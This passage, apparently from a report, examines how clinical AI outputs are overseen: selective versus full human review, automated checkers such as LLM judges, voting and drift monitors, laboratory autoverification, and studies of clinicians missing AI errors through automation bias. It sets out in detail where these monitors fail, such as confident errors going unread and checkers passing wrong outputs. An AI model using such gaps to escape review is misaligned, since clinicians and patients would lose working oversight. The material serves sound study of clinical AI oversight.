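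Selective review leaves fewer errors than full review when the share of errors the scorer captures, multiplied by the clinicians' catch rate on the outputs they review, exceeds their catch rate under full review. In the example, the two arrangements tie because 80% times 75% is 60%, the catch rate under full review. The choice depends on how many errors the scorer captures and how much a heavier load lowers the clinicians' catch rate. If load had no effect, full review would catch more errors than selective review with any scorer that missed some.

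A hospital with fixed staff hours could spend two and a half times as long on each output if it reviewed only the 4,000 selected outputs instead of all 10,000. Errors are also more common among the selected outputs, at one in ten compared with one in twenty overall, which may keep reviewers more alert.

The calculation so far assumes that clinicians never overturn a correct output. Ballerini warns that a reviewer who misunderstands the software may reject valid results, and full review gives clinicians more chances to do so. Clinicians would read 9,500 correct outputs under full review and 3,600 under selective review. If they wrongly overturned 2% of these, they would add 190 errors under full review and 72 under selective review. Even if full review did not lower the 75% catch rate, it would leave 315 errors, compared with 272 under selective review. The two methods would leave the same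 number of errors if clinicians overturned about one in eighty correct outputs.

### The SCOUT trial

A randomised trial at Fuwai Hospital in Beijing compared selective review with full review directly. A speaker from the hospital presented it at the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) congress on 29 August 2026. According to the talk's title on the programme page, ESC's *Clinicians need to review only half of LLM outputs* (2026), reviewing half is enough "to preserve diagnostic accuracy". As of early October 2026, no abstract, preprint or paper with the trial's numbers appears to be public. The team's registry record, filed in February, describes the planned trial.

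*Scalable Clinical Oversight of Large Language Models Via Uncertainty Triangulation (SCOUT)*, a copy of the registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a system in which a physician reviews only the uncertain cases. The main model, DeepSeek-V3.1, classifies cases of coronary heart disease by subtype. To gauge uncertainty, the system checks whether a structurally different language model disagrees with the diagnosis, whether the main model gives different answers when run several times on the same case, and whether a checker model finds logical flaws in the written reasoning. Cases with low uncertainty go through without physician review. A physician reviews the others, with the main model's reasoning and the results of the checks on screen.

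Seven cardiologists, from junior residents to attending physicians, were to work under both arrangements. In the comparison arrangement, they reviewed every case and could see the same model's answers and reasoning, so the trial isolates the effect of leaving some outputs unread. But they knew which arrangement they were using, which may have made them work faster or more carefully.

According to the record's description, every clinician reviews all 110 cases under both arrangements, but its list of trial arms assigns 54 cases to full review and 56 to selective review. The clinicians may have remembered some cases if they saw them twice, or had an easier set under one arrangement if the cases differed.

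The main outcome is the average time a physician spends per case, according to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the record. Selective review has a built-in advantage on that measure because cases the physician doesn't open take none of their time. Diagnostic accuracy, which matters more to patients, is a secondary outcome. The team aimed to show that accuracy under selective review was "non-inferior", meaning not worse than under full review by more than a set margin, but the record does not give the margin.

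A trial of this size also provides little evidence about the unread outputs. If the system accepted half of 56 cases, no physician reviewed those 28 diagnoses. Even if one in twenty such diagnoses were wrong on average, a batch of 28 would contain no errors about a quarter of the time. Adding more cardiologists would not help, since the software would accept the same 28 diagnoses whoever reviewed the rest. The claim about "half" of outputs may hold for these cases and this model, but it gives other hospitals little reason to adopt the same share.

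### Learning from clinicians' corrections

In SCOUT, the uncertainty comes from comparing and criticising models. Oni and colleagues instead derive it from clinicians' corrections, in a method they call evidence-calibrated selection. This is possible because their model's mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of decision. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of all decisions but only 5% of the errors. Stem cell transplants and the accompanying high-dose chemotherapy made up 9% of decisions and 34% of the errors, because the records often omitted whether doctors had planned the transplant from the start or turned to it after a relapse.

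The method groups similar changes of treatment and counts what clinicians decided in each group. Suppose clinicians reviewed 18 changes of one kind and judged 17 to be new lines of treatment. The method adds one to the 17 and two to the 18, so that a small sample can't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%. This gives a 90% chance (18/20) that another change of this kind is a new line. Before adjusting for the model's own record, the estimated chance of error is therefore 10% when the model calls such a change a new line and 90% when it does not.

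Next, it counts how often clinicians have overturned the model on calls of that type. The starting assumption has the weight of four reviewed cases:

Estimated chance of error = (calls overturned + 4 × starting estimate) / (calls reviewed + 4)

If clinicians have reviewed 16 "new line" calls and overturned one, the estimated overturn rate for those calls is (1 + 0.4) / 20, or 7%. If they have reviewed two "no new line" calls and overturned both, the estimate is (2 + 3.6) / 6, or 93%. The formula relies mostly on the clinicians' general pattern at first, and more on the model's track record as reviews accumulate.

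A patient's confidence score is the product of the scores for each decision, so a patient with three decisions at 93% gets about 80%. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores, and the method uses their answers to update its counts and as precedents in the model's instructions. Every decision starts with a score of 50%, so the first round picks the patients with the longest histories, who have the most decisions.

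Reviewers can also use the scores to estimate how many errors remain in the decisions they haven't read. If the decisions for 50 of 100 patients go unread and their average chance of containing a mistake is 10%, about five are probably wrong, so the estimated residual error rate across all 100 is 5%.

Oni and colleagues tested the method by simulation on 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, whose treatment histories clinicians had already classified for another study. They repeatedly drew groups of 100 patients and recorded how many patients in each group clinicians would have had to review before only 5% of the group had wrong classifications that no clinician had reviewed.

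| How the next patients are chosen | Share reviewed before residual error falls to 5% |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of which patients are wrong | 29.8% |

A hospital or company could not have stopped reviewing at 44.6%, because it would not have known that the residual error had reached 5%. It would have had to rely on the estimated error, which reached 5% only after clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of patients. The estimate erred on the safe side, since the true figure by then was 2.1% and was not above 5% in any of the simulated groups. The method's practical advantage was substantial, because with the model's own stated confidence, the estimate did not fall below 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84% of patients.

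The simulation treats the clinicians' classifications as correct and assumes that review fixes every error in a patient's history, though real reviewers would miss some. All the simulated groups came from the same 136 patients, so the results show little about other diseases or other clinicians. A 5% residual error is easier to accept here than in cancer screening, because a mistake in these histories distorts a research comparison but doesn't directly change anyone's treatment.

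### Errors with high confidence

Critics of selective review worry most about wrong outputs with high confidence scores, because no clinician will read them. When a laboratory changes its units, hundreds of these errors can occur at once. In the 10,000-output example, 100 errors went unread, all in cases the scorer had rated as safe.

Ballerini describes a case of this kind in trial monitoring. Software tracks the number of side effects each hospital reports and treats one with unusually few as efficient. A human monitor knows that the hospital recently changed investigators and that overworked staff have been failing to record patients' symptoms, so the low count may be a danger sign. The software has no data on staffing, so nothing would lead it to mark its result as uncertain, and a system that escalated only uncertain results would not send this one for human review.

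Supporters reply that random audits exist to find such errors. These audits select outputs regardless of confidence score, so a wrong output with a score of 99% is as likely to be sampled as any other. Hospitals cannot rely on complaints to find these errors. Price, in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, points out that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that reporting to the FDA is patchy even when a specific patient is injured and the link to AI is obvious. Worse performance in one group of patients may never be reported.

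Evidence-calibrated selection would benefit from an audit too. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores, so its evidence about routine decisions comes mainly from patients whose histories also contain a difficult decision. If routine decisions are wrong more often in unreviewed patients, the estimated residual error will be too low. This did not happen in the simulation, but a company using the method on new data could detect it only by reviewing a random sample of high-confidence patients.

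Reviewing a random sample works well for errors with a common cause. If a change of units made one in ten of the unread outputs wrong, a random sample of 50 of them would contain about five errors. A clinician who saw the same implausible blood result five times would soon suspect a problem at the laboratory.

Scattered errors are harder to find this way. In the 10,000-output example, 100 of the 6,000 unread outputs are wrong, and a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 43% of the time. Even if clinicians audited 600 outputs and recognised every error, they would correct about ten and leave about 90 in effect. The hospital could use the result to estimate its residual error rate and send more outputs to clinicians in future, but the audit would not help the patients affected by the remaining errors.

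## The case for software that checks software

In the example of 10,000 outputs, selective review left 6,000 unread, of which 100 were wrong. A random audit of 600 of these corrected about ten errors. Suppose software checked all 6,000 instead. If it caught 60% of the errors and wrongly flagged 2% of the correct outputs, it would send clinicians 178 outputs, 60 of them wrong. Clinicians would read less than a third as many outputs as in the audit and correct about six times as many errors.

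Supporters of automated checkers argue that only software can review every output as fast as other software produces it, and that a mediocre check of every output can find more errors than a careful check of a few. Assuming that the checker catches 60% of errors would be too generous if it tended to miss the same errors as the first model.

Software checks are also cheap. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool at Duke University's hospitals that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record (unrelated to the Beijing trial called SCOUT). In the 30 days to 23 September 2026, a Scout task cost an average of $0.25 in model charges. If checking an output cost the same, checking 10,000 would cost about $2,500. A clinician who spent 15 minutes rereading the record for each output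 would need 2,500 hours.

Using software to check software has supporters in research, hospitals and trials, but none of them wants to remove people. In *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues at Stanford use software to find suspicious cases and physicians to settle them, because "GPU hours are elastic; physicians' hours are not". The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which both built and evaluated Scout, requires automated audits of its most widely shared tasks. DCRI, a trial organisation, lists supervisory agents as one way to extend oversight but warns that they add fragility.

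### Kinds of automated checker

The simplest checkers apply fixed rules. A pharmacy system, for example, can stop any dose outside a drug's permitted range. In trial screening, a model might mark a man as eligible because his kidney function is described as "stable" in a clinic letter. A rule-based checker can look up his latest laboratory result, find a filtration rate of 24 where the trial requires at least 30, and block the output. Rules give the same answer every time, and staff can test each one in advance. But they require structured data and catch only the contradictions that someone anticipated.

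A second model, trained separately, can catch errors that no rule describes. For example, a programme could run two mammography models from different developers and send a radiologist every examination where their scores differ widely. The trial at Fuwai Hospital used a structurally different language model in this way. Two models that learned from similar images or text may still make the same mistakes.

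A cheaper method is to run one model several times and count the votes. Suppose a single run catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If five runs made their mistakes independently, the results would depend on how many votes it took to flag an output:

| Votes needed | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 80% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
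| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |

Requiring four of five runs to flag an error almost eliminates false alarms but misses more errors than a single run. The gains are smaller in practice because runs of the same model are not independent. If a model misunderstands a medical term, it may make the same mistake in all five runs, and voting will not correct it.

An LLM judge grades an output against written criteria. It suits free text, which rules handle badly. For example, a judge might check whether a discharge summary lists every drug the patient went home with and mentions the allergy in the admission note. *NPCBench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about nasopharyngeal cancer care, uses a judge that marks each criterion separately. Physicians can compare their marks with the judge's on each criterion, which would be harder with one overall grade.

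Other tools, such as Scout, cite a source for every claim, and a clinician can click on the citation to see the original note or laboratory value. In an earlier trial, staff checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found none that were made up. But a cited answer can still be wrong. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task before its clinical use found that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke now has Scout copy medication details word for word and does not let it calculate doses.

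Drift monitors track the pattern across many outputs instead of checking each one. Suppose a system classifies 300 hospital stays a week and normally labels 36 of them (12%) as heart attacks. Chance alone would rarely push the weekly count above 53, which is three standard deviations higher, so staff could set an alarm there. If a laboratory changed the unit in which it reported troponin, the count might pass 100 in the first week. The alarm would show that something had changed but not which classifications were wrong. It would also miss an error present from the start.

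### One output through the chain

Hospitals and sponsors can combine these checkers. Take the trial participant who spent three nights in hospital with chest pain. His case might pass through six stages:

1. The main model reads the discharge letter and blood results, classifies the stay as a heart attack and cites the passages it relied on.
2. Fixed rules check that the stay falls within the trial's follow-up period, that the troponin result has the expected unit, and that at least one value is above the laboratory's limit. If a rule fails, the case goes straight to a clinician.
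3. An LLM judge receives the hospital file, the classification and the trial's written definition of a heart attack. It marks each part of the definition as met, not met or unclear, and estimates a 20% chance that the classification is wrong.
4. The system compares that estimate with the escalation limit. If the limit is 5%, the case goes to a clinician.
5. A physician reads the file, sees that the judge found no symptoms or heart-tracing changes typical of a heart attack, and confirms or changes the classification.
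6. A log records the original output, the version of each model, the result of each check and the physician's decision.

In this example, the limit applies to the estimated chance of error in a single output. Staff would choose it using past cases with known answers, as in selective review. A sponsor could also set limits on severity, so that every death went to the committee regardless of the judge's score. A limit on a stream of outputs, such as the weekly count of heart attacks, could pause the system instead of escalating one case.

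Scout logs every use of a saved task, with its response, citations and cost. If someone later discovers a fault, staff can use the log to find the users it may have affected. They can also rerun old tasks after a model changes.

### When a checker fails

Some failures are obvious, such as when the judge times out or returns an answer the system cannot read. *NPCBench* handled these by retrying incomplete judgments up to four times. In a clinical system, an output that still has no valid check after several tries should go to a person, because treating a missing check as a pass would let every output through whenever the checker broke.

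A check can also work correctly but run at the wrong time. In May 2026 the Duke team found that Scout's evidence retrieval could, in rare cases, fail partway through a task. Scout checked for evidence only once, before it wrote the answer, so it could in principle have given an answer without supporting evidence. The team moved the check to the last step before the answer and added two tests that run before every release.

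A checker can also flag too many cases. If a software update made it flag half of them, the queue for clinicians would grow until they rushed their reviews or patients had to wait. A hospital therefore needs a limit on the number of escalations as well as on each score, and a plan for what to suspend when escalations exceed their limit.

The most dangerous failure occurs when a checker runs normally but passes wrong outputs. The automated system would not reveal this, because the reassuring scores come from the same checker, so people have to read some of the outputs it passed.

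### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Ye and colleagues tested automated checking on MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions for measuring how well AI models calculate medical scores. Each question pairs a patient's case notes with one of 55 calculations that doctors often use, such as a score for the risk of stroke. To produce the answer key for the 1,047 test questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from the notes and scripts calculated the scores. The benchmark's developers reported reviewing all the test questions by hand.

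In the first pass, the researchers gave an auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the notes, the question, the stored answer and its derivation. They let the model search the web and told it to object only to errors that mattered clinically. They ran it five times on each question and flagged an answer as a likely error if at least four runs rejected it. 279 answers (26.6%) met this threshold, spread across 40 of the 55 calculations.

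One flagged answer depended on a patient's albumin, a protein in the blood. GPT-4 had recorded a value of 17.1 grams per decilitre, which is physiologically impossible. The figure was his haemoglobin, and the notes gave no albumin value. A fixed rule with a plausible range for albumin would have caught this without a language model. Catching other errors took more understanding, such as recognising that a question required a sodium correction for high blood sugar in a patient whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

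A physician picked seven flagged answers in his own specialty and agreed with the software's criticism of all seven. This is weak evidence, because he chose the cases and read the criticism before deciding. Software that was right only two times in three would still be right on all seven about 6% of the time.

In the second pass, which was a better test, a new set of runs received only the notes and the question and calculated the score from scratch. At least four of five runs agreed on an answer for 887 questions. For 220 of these, the agreed answer differed from the stored one by more than 5%, and for another 66, the runs agreed that the question could not be answered. Three physicians then recalculated 50 of these 286 disputed cases without seeing either answer. The stored answer matched the physician's in 10 cases and the new one in 37.

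The 50 cases came from those with the largest disagreements, so the 80% error rate among them does not apply to the stored answers overall. Physicians were still needed because the new answer also failed to match theirs in 13 cases. If the software had replaced the stored answers by itself, about a quarter of its corrections in this group would have been wrong in the physicians' judgment.

Physicians did 57 reviews, equal to about one in twenty of the 1,047 questions. Ye and colleagues do not report how long the reviews took. At an assumed ten minutes each, they would take under ten hours, compared with 175 hours for reviewing every question. A live clinical system would save less time, because physicians would have to settle every disputed case and also review the 160 questions on which the five runs did not agree. Those 446 cases, or 43% of the total, would take about 74 hours at the same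 rate.

The audit supports the claim that checking everything can find errors that earlier human review missed. Flagging also made good use of physicians' time, since they disagreed with 40 of the 50 stored answers they checked. If about 30% of all the stored answers were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have contained only about 15 errors. But physicians read none of the answers that the software accepted, so nobody knows how many errors it missed.

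### Automatic release of laboratory results

Hospital laboratories have used software to clear routine results since long before language models existed. After an analyser measures a blood sample, the software checks the result against fixed rules. Results that pass go straight into the patient's record, and laboratory staff review the rest and may repeat the test. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, an American standards body, calls this autoverification and defines it as accepting or rejecting results for automatic delivery according to preset criteria.

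The general standard is CLSI's *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006). A later CLSI guideline, *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, adds directions for particular kinds of test. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* describes a system for blood-clotting tests that uses the usual rules. The system holds a result if the analyser has failed its quality control or reported an error, if the value is dangerously abnormal or outside a set range, or if a comparison with the patient's last test (a delta check) shows too large a change.

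Many laboratories release about three-quarters of results this way. The clotting system released 79% of 83,699 samples, and a thyroid test system described in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* released 75% of 57,488. Rates vary with the rules and the patients. In *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, pass rates at 20 laboratories rose by 19% to 51% after researchers improved the rules, but one laboratory still passed only 43% of its reports.

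The rate also depends on what a laboratory counts. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, the rules cleared 71% of individual tests but only 21% of tubes, presumably because most tubes undergo several tests and one test that fails the rules holds the whole tube for review. The same would happen with eligibility screening. If a checker cleared 95% of judgments on single criteria, independently of one another, about half of the patients assessed against 13 criteria would still need a clinician's review.

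*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to set the limits for automatic release, using more than three million results. The limits were the normal reference range, the same range widened by the permitted measurement error, and the 2nd and 98th percentiles. With a wider range, the software releases more results, including more wrong ones.

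Laboratories have advantages that most clinical AI lacks. A potassium result has a known plausible range, the patient often has an earlier result for comparison, and staff can test the analyser every day with samples of known concentration. A model's classification of a hospital stay, by contrast, has no plausible range to check it against. The laboratory precedent is strongest for numerical outputs and for rules that compare an output with laboratory data, and weaker for an LLM judge reading free text.

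### Checking the checker

Critics object that a software checker needs its own checker, and that adding a third program only moves the problem. Laboratories have faced a version of this problem. *Development and implementation of an LIS based validation system for autoverification* describes software built to test a laboratory's release rules, partly because staff who test rules by hand grow careless or misjudge results. Even with such software, a person still has to decide what the right answers are.

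Supporters reply that people can measure the checker's error rate on a sample they have labelled themselves, without reviewing every decision. The thyroid laboratory did this in a trial run in which its rules passed 4,540 results. Two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of them and found none that the rules should have stopped. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, or about 90 of the 4,540 results.

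*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how models review patients' charts, takes its reference answers from a group of three models. Clinicians checked a sample and agreed with the reference answers in 64 of the 70 cases with a defined answer (91%). But the clinicians had read the models' reports before giving their own verdicts, which may have raised the agreement.

A random sample will contain few of the rare cases in which a checker is most likely to fail. For *NPCBench*, physicians therefore labelled extra cases in which judgments disagreed or patient safety was at stake. Such a sample helps find weaknesses, but its raw error rate overstates the rate in ordinary use. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) looks for unsafe steps behind correct AI diagnoses. A judge scores every case, and physicians label a sample. To correct for uneven sampling, the paper weights each labelled case in inverse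 proportion to its chance of selection.

Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and physicians label 100 flagged outputs and 100 of the others. Each flagged output in the sample represents 10, and each unflagged one represents 90. If physicians find 80 errors among the flagged outputs and one among the rest, the estimate is 800 + 90 = 890 errors in all, of which the judge caught 90%. The estimate of missed errors is imprecise because it rests on a single error in 100 labelled outputs, and the true number could be anywhere from a handful to nearly 500.

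The labels can be wrong too. Only one physician recalculated each disputed MedCalc-Bench case, and some questions had several defensible answers, for example when a patient's notes covered months of illness and the question didn't specify which day to score. Errors in an answer key also spread to whatever developers build with it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model. The copy trained on the stored answers scored 62.6%, and the copy trained on the new answers scored 71.4%. They graded both against new answers, which favoured the second copy.

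Validation also goes out of date. The *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics*, written for Croatian laboratories, require staff to test every rule before results go out automatically, and to stop automatic release if any criterion fails. CLSI's general standard includes periodic revalidation. For a language model, the equivalent would be revalidation on a new labelled sample whenever the main model, the judge or the mix of patients changed.

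Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved Scout task. A clinician who writes a task for personal use must check every result. Before a task can be shared with up to 20 people, a team must evaluate at least 30 runs. For tasks open to all eligible users, Duke requires continuing automated fact-checking, comparisons between cases and audits by an LLM judge. People always review the judge's findings before anyone reports them as fact. By August 2026, only two of 752 saved tasks had reached that stage, and nobody had independently validated the thresholds.

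## Do clinicians notice the model's errors?

All three views depend on clinicians recognising wrong outputs. Selective review needs this for the doubtful cases, automated checkers need it for the escalated ones, and full review has no other protection. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, if reviewers caught only 30% of the errors, the hospital would pay for 10,000 reviews to correct 150 outputs, and 350 errors would remain.

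### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can miss errors because of automation bias, falling vigilance or time pressure, and each has a different remedy.

Automation bias occurs when a machine's suggestion changes a reviewer's judgment. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow on a mammogram may dismiss it because the software labeled the image benign. This can happen even when the radiologist isn't tired or rushed. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research that found the bias in people with only one task to do, and more of it when the output was harder to check.

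Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare. Norwegian radiologists found cancer in 0.63% of screening examinations in 2024. If software missed one in ten of those cancers, a radiologist checking its results would see a missed cancer about once in 1,600 examinations, or once in 18 hours of reading at the measured average of 41 seconds per examination. After many correct results in a row, reviewers may also come to believe that checking is unnecessary. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that delegates at a workshop of the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable.

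When software groups breast screening examinations by risk, radiologists reading the high-risk list see cancer more often than they are used to. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may unconsciously change how readily they call women back.

Time pressure affects even reviewers who distrust the software. Many clinicians now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026) point out that hospitals introduce scribes to save time, which puts clinicians under pressure to check the drafts quickly. Clinicians also check the draft after the consultation, so they may have to rely on memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. Tandem Health (2025), which sells a scribe, reports a median editing time of 93 seconds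 for a full note. That is enough time to read a note and correct a few words, but not to compare it with a transcript of a ten-minute conversation.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the clearest measurement of automation bias, a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast image is. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

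A later experiment tested false alarms on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 scans twice, once with AI marks and once without. Some marks pointed to harmless features that resembled an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. The table shows how often readers were right in each experiment, which for the brain scans is the share of readings that called a falsely marked scan unremarkable.

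| Readers | Comparison | With wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% with correct advice | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% with correct advice | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% with correct advice | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | 63.3% without AI | 23.3% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | 60.0% without AI | 46.7% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | 63.3% without AI | 63.3% |

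Falling vigilance cannot explain the mammography results, because the test was short and 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. If very experienced radiologists reviewed every output in the 10,000-output example and caught 45.5% of the errors, they would miss about 270 of the 500.

That estimate may be too pessimistic. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the drop is the loss of useful help. Their figures do not show how the radiologists would have scored without advice. A wrong category also does not always affect the patient. For example, categories 1 and 2 both mean the image shows no sign of cancer.

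A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did include an unaided baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

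The brain scan experiment suggests that experience protects readers better when the error is easy to check. A false mark shows the reader where to look, and an expert can recognise a harmless widening of an artery, but a missed cancer has no mark, so the reader has to search the whole image. Each row of the brain scan results is based on only 30 readings, which is too few to show that the model's errors never mislead experts.

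Radiologists had this problem before modern AI, with computer-aided detection, software that American clinics used from the late 1990s to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites an experiment in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found without the software. It also cites a population-scale study in which the area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, was lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919). The area under the curve is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy image.

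People defer to human advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Independent double reading avoids the risk that a second radiologist will be swayed in the same way by seeing the first one's opinion.

Other specialties show similar effects. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to accept wrong suggestions on hard cases. The guidelines report that no comparable experiment was found in ultrasound.

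### Surgeons who rated answers twice

Written answers pose a different problem because a fluent paragraph can contain one dangerous sentence. *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts notice such errors. Senior surgeons wrote 15 complex scenarios, each with an open question, a reference answer and ten weighted criteria. Five language models answered the questions, and a separate group of senior surgeons rated the answers blind. These raters then saw the reference answers and could revise their ratings.

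After seeing the reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. Before seeing them, they had accepted flawed answers about three times as often as they had rejected sound ones. On the five most heavily weighted criteria, 10.16% of ratings changed from favourable to unfavourable. Patient safety was among the models' lowest-scoring criteria.

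These are shares of all ratings, so they do not show what proportion of flaws the surgeons missed at first, which depends on how many ratings were unfavourable after the second look. In a set of 1,000 ratings, about 76 would have changed to unfavourable. The surgeons would have missed about a quarter of the flaws if 300 ratings ended up unfavourable, and about half if only 150 did.

The reference answers may also have swayed the surgeons. A surgeon who lowered a rating after reading a colleague's answer may have noticed a real mistake or deferred to the colleague. The models were also older ones, such as GPT-4 and o1. Newer models probably make fewer errors in such cases, but the errors that remain could be harder to spot.

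### Errors in clinical notes

AI scribes are a large test of full review in ordinary practice, because a clinician is expected to read and sign every note. A preprint by Bergman and colleagues, posted in August 2026, compared one scribe's notes with clinicians' own notes for 385 consultations in five countries. All its authors worked for the scribe's vendor. *One note in three* reports that clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%.

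If both rates cover all 385 AI notes, the clinicians found errors in about 24 and the software in about 94. The share of faulty notes that the clinicians caught depends on how many of the software's 70 extra notes really were wrong. Assuming the clinicians' own findings were correct, they caught about a quarter of the faulty notes if all 70 were wrong, 41% if half were, and 77% if only one in ten was.

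The reviewer's standard alone can produce a gap this large. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or invented consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models look for errors in the 565 resulting notes. They then had one model review a sample of the suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions, then 79.0% under lenient ones. In another study they cite, counting reasonable clinical inference as supported cut the rate of flagged content by a factor of nearly four on the same notes.

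Having clinicians confirm the software's findings does not fully solve the problem. In blind checks for *One note in three*, one physician upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, but they also accepted all 13 suspected errors that the strict review had rejected. The strict review may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with any flag. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that ten clinicians in a separate vendor study agreed only weakly on whether an automated flag was genuine, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

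Many of the extra findings may also have been minor. In 2024, Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians to review 356 of their own AI-drafted notes using a standard method. According to Medical Economics (2026), the physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%, but judged 94.7% free of significant errors. The clinicians in the vendor's preprint may have reported mainly the errors they considered worth correcting, which would explain part of the gap.

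Planted errors measure detection more reliably because researchers know in advance what is wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which physicians caught between about a quarter and a third of the errors planted in clinical notes, and did no better with wrong statements than with missing ones. Two other studies it cites found higher detection rates for omissions. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and twelve radiologists looking for missing words found 61.8% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to detect because the sentence often stops making sense without them.

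The vendor's comparison alone therefore cannot establish that clinicians miss three-quarters of errors. The results with planted errors make a low catch rate plausible for notes, and the variation among the radiologists shows that the rate also depends heavily on who is reviewing.

### Is review only symbolic?

In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) for the global health network HIFA, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. They argue that oversight that assumes a human is always available is unrealistic and possibly dangerous in many poorer countries, where each clinician has a very large number of patients.

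Two of their other arguments would hold even if every reviewer were attentive. The first is that AI can spread existing inequities further than any single clinician could. The second is that a review process designed around one neutral reviewer does not detect some harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. For example, if software missed more cancers in older women from one ethnic minority, a radiologist reading one image at a time would be unlikely to see the pattern. The authors want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that build and use the software. They would also treat AI output as one contribution to a clinical discussion.

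Some reviewers improve results, so the argument about superficial review may not apply to every setting. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, identified most of its inventions, and made fewer errors overall with its help. They often described the inventions as mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out anything they missed. The trial also did not test AMIE alone, so it cannot show how much the review improved on the model's answers.

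*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) compared the software alone with six radiologists who assigned BI-RADS categories with and without it. The software scored 52.9% on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms in each category. Senior radiologists scored 51.1% alone and 55.0% with the software, and mid-level radiologists scored 46.1% and 56.4%. Both groups therefore improved on the software's own score, even though the seniors' average reading time fell from 52 to 24 seconds. The software's developers ran the study with only six readers, so it does not settle the question.

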